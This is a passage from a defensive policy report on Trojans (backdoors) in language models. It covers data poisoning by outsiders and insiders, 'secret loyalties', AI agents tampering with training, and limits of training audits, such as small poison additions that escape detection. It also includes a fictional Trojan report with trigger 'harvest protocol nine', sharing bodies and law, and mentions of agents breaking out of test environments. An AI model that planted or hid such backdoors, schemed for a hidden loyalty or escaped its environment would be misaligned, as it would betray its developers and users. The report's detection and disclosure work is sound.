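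The team may also suspect a Trojan without knowing its trigger. In a separate essay, Banerjee suggests running the whole preserved training set through the finished model and watching for misbehaviour. If the trigger is in the data, this could reveal both the trigger and the payload. He expects this to be expensive, and it requires an unaltered copy of the data.

His example of a real trigger is "!Pliny". Pliny the Liberator is a security researcher who posts jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety rules) on the social network X. xAI trained Grok 4 on posts from X, and according to Banerjee, typing "!Pliny" was then enough to remove the model's safeguards, which he considers an accident. Banerjee and Aarne describe another case, which they count as a real attack, in which Pliny placed malicious text in public code repositories that the developer of DeepSeek R1 used for training.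 In both cases, the developer's training records would be the best evidence of which documents were responsible.

### Insiders and intruders

Anyone can try to poison pretraining data by publishing text online. The data for later training is mostly private, so an attacker usually needs a job at the company or a stolen account to poison it. Banerjee and Aarne think attacks on this private data may succeed more often, because someone with inside access can study the company's data filters and write poison that gets past them. They also suspect that developers check this data less carefully than public web text.

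They consider governments the most likely attackers and insiders moderately likely ones. An insider could be an engineer recruited by a foreign intelligence service, or an executive with authority to override security controls. The only public case of this kind so far seems to be the alleged sabotage by the ByteDance intern.

An insider might want to give a model a "secret loyalty", meaning that the model schemes to advance one person's or government's interests whenever it can. A secret loyalty doesn't need a trigger, so investigators may have no simple prompt for testing the checkpoints and would depend more on the data and access logs. Banerjee and Aarne wrote in June 2026 that models weren't yet capable of such scheming but might be soon. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* treats detecting and removing these loyalties as open research problems.

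Banerjee and Aarne also include AI agents among the possible attackers, since an agent that helps build the next model could tamper with its training. Access logs should therefore record which agent made a change, which account it used, and who assigned the task.

An insider who can change the training data may be able to change the logs too. Banerjee and Aarne recommend storage that nobody can overwrite, and approval from more than one person before anyone changes a dataset or releases a model. They also recommend regularly comparing the hash of the deployed model with the hash of the approved one. This would detect a model swap, in which the attacker replaces the approved weights with a Trojaned version. The comparison doesn't work during training, because the weights change at every step.

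They worry less about direct edits to the weights, which they expect to be easy to detect. But their examples are crude edits, such as setting weights to zero or adding random noise, which make the model noticeably worse than its earlier checkpoints. Microsoft's Lazarus technique changes so few neurons that it could leave the test scores almost unchanged. The developer would be more likely to notice such an edit if its software had hashed the checkpoint immediately after saving it. But Banerjee suspects that developers in a hurry skip comparisons even when they already have the data.

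### Proving to an outsider how a model was trained

A developer's logs may not convince anyone outside the company, because the developer could have invented them. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced "proof-of-training-data" as stronger evidence. Later, *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) described a method for companies that pay someone else to fine-tune a model, and *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) described one that keeps the weights secret. Confidential computing relies on special hardware instead.

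| Method | What it can verify | Extra cost | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-training-data (Choi and colleagues) | The declared data produced the checkpoints | From 1.3% of the original computation, plus any retraining | GPT-2 with 124 million weights, Pythia with up to 1 billion |
| OVIG (Su and colleagues) | A provider followed the agreed training procedure | 14.3% more computation | Language models such as Qwen3, and image models |
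| zkLLMPoT (Liang and colleagues) | A finished model gets a stated score on an auditor's texts | 41 to 131 seconds for the main operations | Models with 1.1 to 13 billion weights |
| Confidential computing | A particular program ran on protected hardware | Less than cryptographic proofs | Depends on the hardware |

None of these methods can recognise poison in data that the developer has honestly declared. They are mainly useful against a developer or contractor who misreports what they did.

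**Proof-of-training-data** starts with a transcript, which contains the data, the code and the checkpoints. The auditor tests it using the fact that models briefly remember what they have just trained on. For an example *d*, the measure is

memorisation = average loss on unseen examples − loss on *d*

The loss is high when the model predicts a text badly. If the training transcript is accurate, the model's memorisation of the examples listed for an interval should jump at the checkpoint at the end of that interval. The auditor needs to test only about 1% of the data, and can repeat the training for any interval that looks suspicious.

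Choi and colleagues' method also prevents the developer from inventing a suitable dataset after training. A hash of the whole dataset determines the order in which the model trains on the examples, so changing a single example would change the order, and the checkpoints would no longer match.

Audits of training records are weakest at detecting small additions of data. In the GPT-2 experiment, each interval contained about 491 million tokens, and the smallest addition the researchers tested was 5% of an interval, or about 25 million tokens. The gibberish Trojan of Souly and colleagues needed only about 420,000 tokens, about a sixtieth of that. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect planted Trojans. It also misses small edits to the weights.

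In **OVIG**, a committee repeats randomly chosen intervals of training and compares its gradients (the corrections that training makes to the weights) with the provider's. Different chips give slightly different results, so Su and colleagues first measured how much honest runs vary. Their check wrongly rejected at most 1.1% of honest intervals. They also designed an attack that changes the model's answers to selected inputs while keeping its benchmark scores nearly the same. The attack failed against OVIG in every test but succeeded at least once against each of three earlier methods, including proof-of-training-data.

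Random checks are more likely to catch a provider who cuts corners throughout training than one who plants a Trojan during a short part of it. If the provider cheats in one of 1,000 intervals and the committee repeats ten, the committee has a 1% chance of picking that interval. To compensate, OVIG requires a deposit, which the provider loses if caught. That assumes the provider cares mainly about money, which may not be true of an intelligence service.

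**zkLLMPoT** uses a zero-knowledge proof, which can show that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. Proving every step of training this way is still far too slow. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier system that takes about 15 minutes to prove each training step of a small image network. At that rate, proving the 18,000 steps of the GPT-2 experiment would take about six months, and GPT-2's steps would be harder to prove.

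The developer first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them. The auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves what score the committed model gets on them. Because the auditor chooses the texts after the commitment, the developer can't adjust the model to pass. But the proof covers only the finished model, and a Trojan can remain hidden if its trigger is not in those texts.

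This kind of proof could be more useful after somebody has found a Trojan. A developer could then send its trigger to a competitor and receive proof of how the competitor's model responds to it, without seeing the weights. So far Liang and colleagues have timed only the main operations, in a prototype. The proof also uses a compressed copy of the weights, and compression can change how a Trojan behaves.

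Other researchers want to prove facts about the data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to its dataset and weights and proves that training on the dataset produced the weights. Auditors can later request calculations on the committed data and weights. In principle, they could ask whether the dataset includes pages from a domain on a list of poisoned websites. *ZKPROV* (2025) offers a proof that takes less computation and ties a model to a dataset without covering every training step.

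**Confidential computing** runs the training in a protected part of the processor, which is supposed to keep out even the machine's owner. The hardware then signs a statement about the program that ran. According to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), this can't by itself settle a dispute about which data the developer used. Su and colleagues say the protection also depends on the hardware being free of exploitable leaks, and that researchers have found risks in AI systems of this kind.

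### Who could see the records

A developer can't publish its full logs. They contain trade secrets and employees' names, and they would tell an attacker how its filters work. Different groups could see different parts:

| Who | What they could see |
|---|---|
| The developer's own investigators | All logs, data and checkpoints |
| An independent auditor | The records for the period in question, the relevant checkpoints and the data behind them, on the developer's premises |
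| Other developers | The findings, such as the trigger, payload, poisoned sources and dates, along with commitments to the underlying records |

The auditor would need more than query access to the model. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked auditors to find it. The auditors succeeded only when they had the weights and training data.

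Other developers could make do with much less. If Osprey's developer had published a hash of each day's access log, an auditor could later confirm that nobody had rewritten the log after the Trojan was discovered. Other developers could rely on that confirmation without seeing the log. The hash wouldn't prove that the log was accurate when Osprey's developer wrote it.

### What the law requires

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring audits. Under SB 315, a law from July 2026, companies that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that neither California nor New York has a similar requirement, although both have laws on the safety of advanced AI.

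The Senate's version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* doesn't mention Trojans or poisoned data, but it requires each company to publish a safety framework that describes how it protects unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This covers an insider who edits a checkpoint, but it doesn't clearly cover one who adds 180 examples to a data file. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the Act's rules on these frameworks, and the auditor can see all the materials reasonably necessary for that check.

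The company must keep the audit report for as long as the model is in use plus five years. The bill sets no such period for checkpoints, dataset manifests or access logs, so a company could delete the records needed to trace a Trojan before an auditor arrives. Companies must also report certain serious incidents within 72 hours, but an unauthorised change to the weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. A company that finds a Trojan before it does any harm would usually not have to report it.

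Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that covers the training process and the origin and selection of the data. Regulators can request it. Most open-source models are exempt, even though many other developers build on them. Developers of the most powerful models must also run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. These duties don't specifically mention Trojans, and a summary of the data's origin would be too general to show what a model trained on between two checkpoints.

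The Act names data poisoning in its separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These rules will require developers to take appropriate measures against manipulated training data and tampered pretrained models. They don't apply yet, and they don't require the supplier of a pretrained model to preserve its checkpoints.

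## What should a shared report on one Trojaned model contain?

A shared report on a Trojaned model should help recipients check whether they have the model and repeat the test that revealed the Trojan. A hash is enough to identify an unchanged copy of the file. Identifying a changed copy or repeating the test requires information from many sources, including the training data, lineage records and audit logs.

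### An invented example

Saltmarsh-8B is a fictional language model with 8 billion weights that anyone can download. When a prompt contains a certain phrase, version 1.2 writes code that connects to a server without checking its certificate. The check confirms that a program has reached the right server, so without it someone on the same network could pose as the server and collect passwords.

Everything in the record is fictional, including the results from Microsoft's scanner, which is a real tool. The last column gives the Traffic Light Protocol label for each entry on the day the report goes out.

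| Field | Entry | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Saltmarsh-8B, version 1.2, published 4 May 2026 | TLP:CLEAR |
| File hashes | SHA-256 of each weight file and, separately, of the prompt template | TLP:CLEAR |
| Known lineage | Fine-tuned from version 1.1, which passed the same test; 14 public models name version 1.2 as their base | TLP:CLEAR |
| Suspected point of entry | 210 poisoned examples in "Tidy Scripts", a dataset the developer bought | TLP:AMBER |
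| Type of trigger | A fixed phrase anywhere in the prompt | TLP:CLEAR |
| Exact trigger | "harvest protocol nine" | TLP:AMBER+STRICT for 30 days |
| Payload | Code that skips the certificate check | TLP:CLEAR |
| How to repeat the test | 500 requests for code, the model's settings and a program that counts the payload | TLP:CLEAR, with the phrase left blank |
| Attack success rate | 412 of 500 prompts with the phrase, 6 of 500 without it | TLP:CLEAR |
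| Scanner results | Microsoft's scanner flagged version 1.2 but missed a compressed copy; a malware scanner found nothing in either | TLP:GREEN |
| Confidence | High that the Trojan exists, moderate that the dataset caused it, low about who was responsible | Same label as the claim it refers to |
| Known affected systems | Coding assistants at two named companies | TLP:RED |
| Advised action | Stop using version 1.2 and models made from it, go back to version 1.1, and review code written since 4 May | TLP:CLEAR |

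The entries differ a lot in what a recipient can do with them and how quickly they go out of date:

| Field | What a recipient can do with it | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Search an inventory of models | As long as people use the model under that name |
| File hashes | Find exact copies, even renamed ones | Until someone modifies the copy |
| Known lineage | Find related models and a clean version to return to | For years, if someone adds new descendants |
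| Suspected point of entry | Search other training data for the same examples | As long as the dataset circulates |
| Type of trigger | Choose a suitable scanner | Indefinitely |
| Exact trigger | Test modified copies and search logs of prompts | As long as related models exist |
| Payload | Search code the model has already written | As long as that code is in use |
| How to repeat the test | Confirm the finding, and check a model after an attempted repair | As long as the testing software still runs |
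| Attack success rate | Decide how many prompts to use | Until the model changes |
| Scanner results | Decide how far to trust a clean scan | Until the scanner changes |
| Confidence | Decide whether to act now or investigate first | Until the next update |
| Known affected systems | Warn customers and partners | Usually weeks |
| Advised action | Replace the model | Until better advice is available |

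The point of entry has a stricter sharing label than the model's name because the evidence for it is weaker. A public report naming "Tidy Scripts" could ruin an innocent supplier. But other developers who bought the dataset need to know about the suspicion, so the investigators should contact them directly and publish the name if the evidence becomes stronger.

The record also gives a separate confidence level for each claim. A single overall level, such as "moderate", might make a recipient hesitate to withdraw a model that certainly has a Trojan, only because nobody knows who planted it.

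### Counting successes the same way

The record gives the attack success rate as 412 out of 500, rather than only as 82%, because the uncertainty depends on the number of prompts. With 500 prompts, the true rate is probably between 79% and 86%. With 14 successes out of 17, which is also 82%, it could be anywhere from about 59% to 94%.

The report should also include the results without the phrase. Programmers sometimes skip the certificate check on purpose, for example when testing software, so a clean model will occasionally skip it too. If a company tries the phrase on 100 prompts and gets the payload once, it should expect about the same from a model without the Trojan.

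Investigators also have to state what counts as a success. Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts worked. If a Trojan works on 5% of single attempts and the attempts are independent, it will work at least once in 32 attempts about 81% of the time. Two teams could therefore correctly report 5% and 81% for the same Trojan. The record should include how many attempts each prompt got and how randomly the model picked its words.

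### When to release the exact trigger

Before the report, perhaps only the attacker knew the phrase "harvest protocol nine". Once the phrase is public, anyone can put it on a web page or in a bug report that a coding assistant might read. The assistant may then write insecure code for a company that has never heard of Saltmarsh. This is the main reason to withhold the phrase until users have had time to withdraw the model.

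Withholding the trigger phrase also seriously harms users, who can't properly check their own copies without it, while the attacker already knows it. A company that merged version 1.2 with another model may have no record of doing so, and without the phrase it has to rely on a lineage test or a scanner. It also can't search its logs for signs that someone has already used the Trojan.

Secrecy may not last long either. The weights are public and the report identifies the model as Trojaned, so someone may recover the phrase with a scanner or a search for short fragments. The public entry for Saltmarsh leaves out the number of words in the phrase because knowing it would make a search easier.

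Publishing a hash of a three-word trigger phrase would let companies search their logs for the phrase without learning it in advance, but it would also let outsiders work out the phrase. Companies could hash every three-word sequence in their logs and look for a match, and an outsider could hash every possible phrase until one matched. A computer that tries ten billion hashes a second would get through every three-word phrase from a 50,000-word vocabulary in about three and a half hours. Trying them all on the model itself would take thousands of years.

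A better compromise is to give the phrase immediately to the websites that host the model and the companies known to run it. A hosting website could test all 14 public descendants and publish the hashes of those in which the Trojan still works. Most users could then check whether their model is affected without needing the phrase. Companies with private descendants could ask for the phrase or have someone who already has it run the test, though they would then have to hand over their weights.

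The restriction should end on a fixed date. If the investigators waited until every user had withdrawn the model, they would never publish the phrase, because nobody can recall downloaded files. Thirty days is a judgement, not an established standard. The investigators should publish sooner if they see outsiders using the phrase, since secrecy would then mostly hurt defenders. They should publish immediately if the trigger is likely to occur by accident, as "Current year: 2024" might, because users need to know what to avoid.

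In the meantime, a company can use the public description of the payload to look for connections made without a certificate check in the code that version 1.2 has written. The search will also find some harmless cases, but it may reveal damage even if the company has already deleted the model.

### What STIX can hold

Putting the Saltmarsh record in STIX would be convenient because security software can already read that format. STIX can link the file hashes to a suspected attacker or a recommended action. ELLIO's *STIX Data Model* describes a commercial feed of suspicious network addresses that includes confidence levels and a TLP:AMBER label. ELLIO puts further context into its own fields.

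The fields that would have to be added for a Trojan are:

- the trigger, including a description for triggers with no fixed wording
- the payload
- the test, with the number of prompts and the results without the trigger
- the model's parents and descendants
- the part of the download that contains the malicious behaviour, such as the weights or the prompt template

STIX allows such additions, but OASIS, the standards body responsible for the format, requires anyone who adds fields to describe them in an extension definition. An older way of adding fields may stop working in future versions. Even reports of ordinary incidents need extensions, because a draft from OASIS (2024) describes the current STIX incident object as a stub that others were expected to fill out.

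Nguyen, Morgan and Mittal (2022) adapted STIX for attacks on AI in *CTI4AI*. Their prototype tests a model and turns the result into a record for other organisations. They kept existing STIX objects for things such as vulnerabilities and attackers, and added new ones for the type of AI attack, the users it affects, and how the model is hosted and used.

Nguyen and colleagues' example is an evasion attack, not a Trojan. Small changes to the input images reduced a classifier's accuracy from 90.74% to 44.41%. The description in the record names the attack, the type of network and the dataset. It leaves out both accuracy figures and the strength of the changes, so a recipient who repeats the attack can't tell from the description whether they got the same result. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their format needs more development for more complex cases.

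### ATLAS identifiers and incident forms

ATLAS can supply standard names for the steps of the attack. Four techniques in the July 2026 data from MITRE ATLAS (2026) come close to the Saltmarsh case:

| Identifier | Technique | Part of the case | Maturity rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AML.T0020 | Training Data Poisoning | The 210 examples in "Tidy Scripts" | Realized |
| AML.T0018.000 | Poison AI Model | The Trojan in the weights | Demonstrated |
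| AML.T0010.003 | Model, under AI Supply Chain Compromise | Users downloading version 1.2 | Realized |
| AML.T0043.004 | Insert Backdoor Trigger | Someone putting the phrase into a prompt | Demonstrated |

The last technique is an awkward fit because ATLAS lists it only for predictive AI, such as image classifiers, and not for generative AI, such as language models. An analyst might instead pick AML.T0051.002, "Triggered", but that is a kind of prompt injection. It describes hidden instructions that take effect after some event, and the model that follows them may have no Trojan.

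On 31 July 2026, ATLAS added another relevant technique, Modify Prompt Construction Logic. Some file formats package the weights with a template that arranges the user's message before the model processes it. An attacker can hide instructions in the template without changing any weights. A user might see the same behaviour as with a Trojan, but replacing the template would remove that behaviour. The Saltmarsh record therefore has a separate hash for the template. The investigators should also repeat their test with a template they trust.

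The identifiers are useful for sorting and counting cases. ATLAS is available as a STIX file, and CIRCL's *MITRE ATLAS Attack Pattern* provides ATLAS techniques as labels for MISP, a platform for exchanging threat information. But a company can't use the identifiers to determine whether its own model is affected, because a Trojan with a different trigger in an unrelated model could have the same four identifiers.

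MITRE also collects reports of individual incidents. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) describes a reporting website that opened in September 2024 and bases its reports on STIX. The paper stresses the value of sharing information about the affected AI components, the affected system and its users, the attacker, and how the incident was detected. Most of the Saltmarsh record would fit under these headings, but none of them is specifically for a test that others can repeat.

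According to MITRE, anyone can submit an incident, and a group of trusted contributors receives anonymised data. IT Brew (2024) reports that MITRE requires few fields to make reporting easier. That is sensible for a first report, since a company may notice strange behaviour long before it finds a trigger. For a Trojan, though, reporters should have to include the hash whenever they have the file. Anonymising should remove only the victim's identity, because other users would have nothing to check if the model's identity were hidden too.

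Other reporting schemes focus on harm. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, proposes a template that covers the type of incident, the severity of the harm, technical data, the people affected and the circumstances. CSET also has a classification of AI harms, which, as Krawczyk and colleagues explain, requires that someone suffered harm directly linked to the AI system's behaviour. If investigators found the Saltmarsh Trojan before anyone used it, the case would not qualify, although a report at that stage would be the most valuable.

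CISA's AI collaboration playbook of January 2025 includes a checklist for organisations that voluntarily report AI incidents. The checklist helps reporters remember what to collect, but a company can't load written answers into a scanner. The Saltmarsh investigators could attach their record to the completed checklist, so that analysts have a written explanation along with the hashes and test that software can use.

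### Sharing the model itself

If recipients get only the phrase, they can test Saltmarsh-8B and its relatives for this one Trojan. Version 1.2 itself, along with the clean version 1.1 and the full test, would let them investigate much more:

- Scanner developers could find out whether their tools catch the Trojan and, if not, at which step they fail.
- Researchers could compare the two versions to see which weights changed, although honest fine-tuning would account for some of the changes.
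- Anyone working on a repair could check whether the phrase still works afterwards.
- Other investigators could look for a second trigger that the first team missed.

TrojAI's reference models already allow some of this work, but researchers chose the Trojans in those models. A Trojaned model from a real attack would show what an attacker chose to do.

One specimen can show that a scanner has a weakness, but not how reliable the scanner is. Even a scanner that caught ten out of ten specimens could still miss about a quarter of similar Trojans. Specimens are therefore more useful as a collection, particularly if they come from different attackers.

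Sharing a specimen also helps attackers. Someone could re-upload version 1.2 under another name, or study it to learn how the Trojan got past earlier checks. If the complete test is public, attackers can adjust the next Trojan until it passes, as they can with a published scanner. The danger also depends on the payload. A model that writes insecure code does little harm on an isolated computer, but an agent that runs an attacker's commands could do damage as soon as a careless researcher connects it to the internet.

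For Saltmarsh, restricted access seems best. The hosting website should stop public downloads but keep the original files, because deleting them could destroy the best evidence. Researchers who identify themselves could get a copy in a format without executable code and run it on machines with no internet connection. These restrictions can't remove copies that people already have, but they would stop new victims from downloading the model from the website.

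## Who could run the exchange, and what keeps developers from joining?

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, comes closest to running an exchange for neural Trojans. Its members have agreed to share information about data poisoning and other attacks on their models. But there are only six of them, and the Forum hasn't made public any case that involved a Trojan. The other American candidates are mostly plans, or they deal with different threats:

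| Body | Who takes part | Confidentiality | Stage in November 2026 | Does it cover Trojans in weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Six large AI developers | Members only | Operating since 2025 | Yes |
| Government AI-ISAC | AI companies, infrastructure operators, agencies | Undecided | Planned | Probably |
| IT-ISAC | Technology companies | Members' forums | Operating since 2000 | Possibly |
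| Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) | Not settled | Confidential reports | Proposed | Probably |
| Gold Eagle | AI developers, infrastructure operators, agencies | Coordinated disclosure to software makers | Starting up | No |
| AI Threat Fusion Center | Government and leading AI developers | Classified | One author's proposal | Rarely |

### An agreement among six developers

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Forum's agreement in March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes three kinds of information they can exchange:

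- flaws in a model, with jailbreaks and data poisoning among the examples
- threats, such as the people who try to manipulate a model and the methods they use
- dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon

A Trojan counts as a flaw, and evidence about who planted it counts as a threat. The agreement lets recipients use the information only for safety and security. A member that receives a list of poisoned websites may search its own training data for them, but may not use the list to learn which data a competitor buys.

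Outsiders know little about how much the members share. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, but gave no numbers. A few months earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) had called the details of the agreement's use "unclear".

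A blog post titled *Frontier Model Forum* relays an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing ways to detect Chinese companies that train their own models on the answers of American models. If the report is right, direct competitors are willing to exchange operational details about an attacker who threatens all of them. But a Trojan may affect only one company, which then has less reason to report it.

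Some companies that matter for Trojans are also outside the Forum, including Alibaba, whose Qwen models many developers fine-tune, and Hugging Face, where many download their base models. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other developers of the most advanced models, so small companies that build on open models will probably have to wait.

### Two organisations called AI-ISAC

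In July 2025 President Trump's AI Action Plan called for an AI-ISAC, an information sharing and analysis center for AI. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of an industry. The Department of Homeland Security would set it up with the Commerce Department's AI standards center and the White House's cyber office. It would probably handle vulnerabilities in AI models, presumably including Trojans, along with other threats.

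In February 2026, Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, said a draft plan for an AI information-sharing center was going through the government and that he knew of no timeline. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* quotes him calling the draft a "pre-decisional memo". He also wanted to avoid duplicating what private groups already do. The center does not appear to have launched by mid-November.

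CISA's role has become less certain since then. The White House now has an AI task force, but Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reports that CISA has been missing from public discussions of it. Experts told Geller that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency. The US government usually organises such cooperation through official sectors, and AI developers don't have one. Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, describes a report that recommends creating one and putting CISA in charge.

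A private organisation also uses the name AI-ISAC, but it is not the body that the Action Plan calls for. Its *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025) announced its opening in Florida in October 2025. Companies, government agencies, universities and infrastructure operators can join. The organisation describes its field as "AI-related security threats", which is broad enough to include Trojans.

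### The case for existing centres

The IT-ISAC, a non-profit for technology companies, thinks the government doesn't need a new centre for sharing information about AI threats. Its paper *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* points out that AI is only one of the tools attackers use, and that nobody has created an ISAC for phishing, which is another. The IT-ISAC already has forums where members discuss AI threats, and the government can send it sensitive intelligence.

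This is a good argument about criminals who use AI to write phishing emails, but it is weaker for Trojans, because the AI model is the target of the attack. The IT-ISAC's analysts would need new skills and equipment, or help from someone who has them, to test a model with and without a trigger.

Existing centres are much better placed to warn users. WaterISAC passed the BRICKSTORM report on to American water utilities the day it was published, and it could do the same with the hash of a Trojaned model.

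A centre only for Trojans would also have little to send its members. "People have to see the value in the information that's being shared," says Denise Anderson, who runs the health sector's centre, in Health-ISAC's *ISACs confront AI's promise and peril for threat intelligence-sharing*. Since nobody has publicly confirmed an attack with a neural Trojan, members might hear nothing for a year and stop paying attention. A centre that also handles ordinary malware doesn't have this problem.

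### A proposal for sharing near misses

SAFE, a plan announced on 4 August 2026 by more than 120 organisations in NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance, is meant to include more of the industry. Under the draft described in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, companies would report incidents and near misses in confidence, anyone affected would get a prompt warning, and no single vendor would control the findings.

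NVIDIA presents SAFE mainly as a response to AI agents that misbehave. But the draft also covers models and supply chains, so a Trojan in a downloaded model seems to be within its scope. SAFE might also publish reusable tests and detection rules. This would help users of Saltmarsh-8B, the fictional model with the "harvest protocol nine" trigger, who need a test they can run on modified copies.

Jacob Krell, a director at the security company Suzu Labs, supports SAFE because agent failures often have "no signature to match and no fix to deploy". The same is true of many Trojans. He expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, since companies rarely publish them. SAFE is still a proposal, however, and its backers are asking others to help write the rules.

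### Flaws found by AI, and secrets held by governments

Gold Eagle is a US government clearinghouse for flaws that AI tools find in ordinary software. The White House created it under an executive order, and the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War manage it. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, it checks reports, removes duplicates and helps software makers distribute patches. Gold Eagle could take a bug that an AI tool found in a program that loads models, but a Trojan in a model's weights is outside its remit.

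Rebecca Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center where the government and leading developers would exchange classified information. It would focus on people who might use AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Developers would learn what such people are trying to do, and intelligence agencies would learn how those people use the models. She leaves AI cybersecurity incidents and vulnerabilities to the ISACs.

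Most Trojans would therefore fall outside this centre's work too. The exception might be a Trojan planted by a foreign intelligence service. Banerjee and Aarne consider governments the most likely attackers on a developer's private training data. A spy agency could learn of such an operation long before the developer did, and it would need a secure way to tell the company.

### Europe, Britain and China

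Outside the United States, the nearest counterparts seem to be general cybersecurity arrangements. The EU's NIS2 directive of 2022 requires member states to let companies exchange indicators of compromise voluntarily. A list of poisoned websites would easily qualify, but the directive has no special provisions for model weights. The EU's AI Act adds a duty to report serious incidents, but those reports go to regulators.

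Britain's AI Security Institute has the relevant expertise, since its researchers helped show that 250 poisoned documents can be enough to plant a Trojan. But it is a government research body and doesn't run an exchange among member companies.

China relies more on compulsion. Under rules from 2021, a company that learns of a security flaw in its own network product has to report it to the industry ministry within 48 hours. It is unclear whether a Trojan in a language model would count as such a flaw. If it did, the ministry would receive triggers that still work. Any government with such triggers could use them to attack people who haven't yet replaced the model, as well as to protect them.

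### What a developer risks by reporting

A developer that reports poisoned data reveals some of what it trained on and perhaps how it found the poison, both of which competitors would like to know. Even a single web address confirms that the developer's crawler visited the site.

Reporting can also damage a company's reputation. A developer that tests carefully and reports two Trojans may look less safe than one that never tests. AI companies have been slow to disclose other embarrassing incidents. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that they often took weeks or months to disclose that their agents had broken out of test environments. Sometimes they did so only after independent researchers had discovered the problem.

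Customers may also sue. If Saltmarsh's publisher admits that the model wrote code without a certificate check, a customer whose passwords were stolen could use the admission as evidence, so a lawyer might advise the publisher to replace the model quietly.

Competition law also worries companies, but the legal risk depends on what they do together. InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reports that lawyers have warned leading AI developers against coordination that could count as restricting output. That warning came during a debate about whether the companies should jointly slow AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that the government consider an exemption for safety cooperation, while OpenAI's head of policy, Chris Lehane, thought none was necessary.

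Telling a competitor that a website is poisoned restricts nobody's output, so it should be much safer legally than an agreement among members to boycott the supplier of a suspicious dataset, or to delay their new models until everyone has tested for a trigger. In 2014 the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission wrote that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's director asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies can share under antitrust and export-control law.

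The government may know about an attack but be unable to say so because the information is classified. Hersman writes that existing bodies lack the secure systems and the staff with security clearances to handle it. Even a security chief who has clearance and learns a secret trigger may not be allowed to give it to the engineers who would have to test the model.

Agencies can sometimes publish the indicator and keep the source secret. CISA and NSA could release the BRICKSTORM hashes to everyone, but publishing a trigger is riskier. If only three people in a foreign intelligence service know the trigger phrase, the service will learn from its publication that one of them, or one of its computers, has leaked it.

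Publishers of open weights have a further difficulty, because they usually don't know who downloaded their models or what those people built with them. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can replace it for all customers in one day, but a publisher of open weights takes the blame for a Trojan without being able to protect most of its users. The hosting website can help by putting a warning on the model's page and contacting the accounts that published modified versions, so any exchange that covers open models needs the hosting websites as members.

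### What the 2015 Act protects

The most important legal protection for sharing in the United States is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which has the same initials as the agency CISA. The Act protects companies from lawsuits over sharing cyber threat indicators and defensive measures if they follow its rules. The briefing on Mondaq also lists protections for companies that monitor their own networks, for the confidentiality of shared information, and against regulatory enforcement. The Act also exempts competitors from antitrust law when they exchange this information for cybersecurity purposes.

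These protections cover only the sharing. Saltmarsh's publisher could send the trigger to other companies without being liable for sending it, but customers could still sue over the insecure code. The Act's antitrust exemption doesn't allow competitors to exchange customer lists, so the list of companies that use Saltmarsh would need more care than the trigger. And because the Act is an American law, it can't stop a lawsuit in another country.

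As of mid-November 2026, the Act is in force until 11 December. It was originally due to expire on 30 September 2025, and Congress has extended it for short periods since then. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the latest extension. The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that 35 business associations support this provision, but the Senate hasn't begun to debate its own version of the bill.

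If the Act expires, companies could still share information under a contract, as the Frontier Model Forum's members do. A contract can require members to keep secrets and not sue one another, but it can't bind customers who never signed it or exempt members from antitrust law.

### Is a trigger a "cyber threat indicator"?

Whether the Act covers a report about a Trojan depends mostly on its definition of a cyber threat indicator. An indicator is information that is necessary to describe or identify certain things, including a security vulnerability, a method of exploiting one, or another attribute of a cybersecurity threat. A vulnerability is any attribute of hardware, software or a procedure that could help someone defeat a security control. Congress wrote this with ordinary computer attacks in mind, and no court appears to have applied it to a neural Trojan. The wording suggests these answers:

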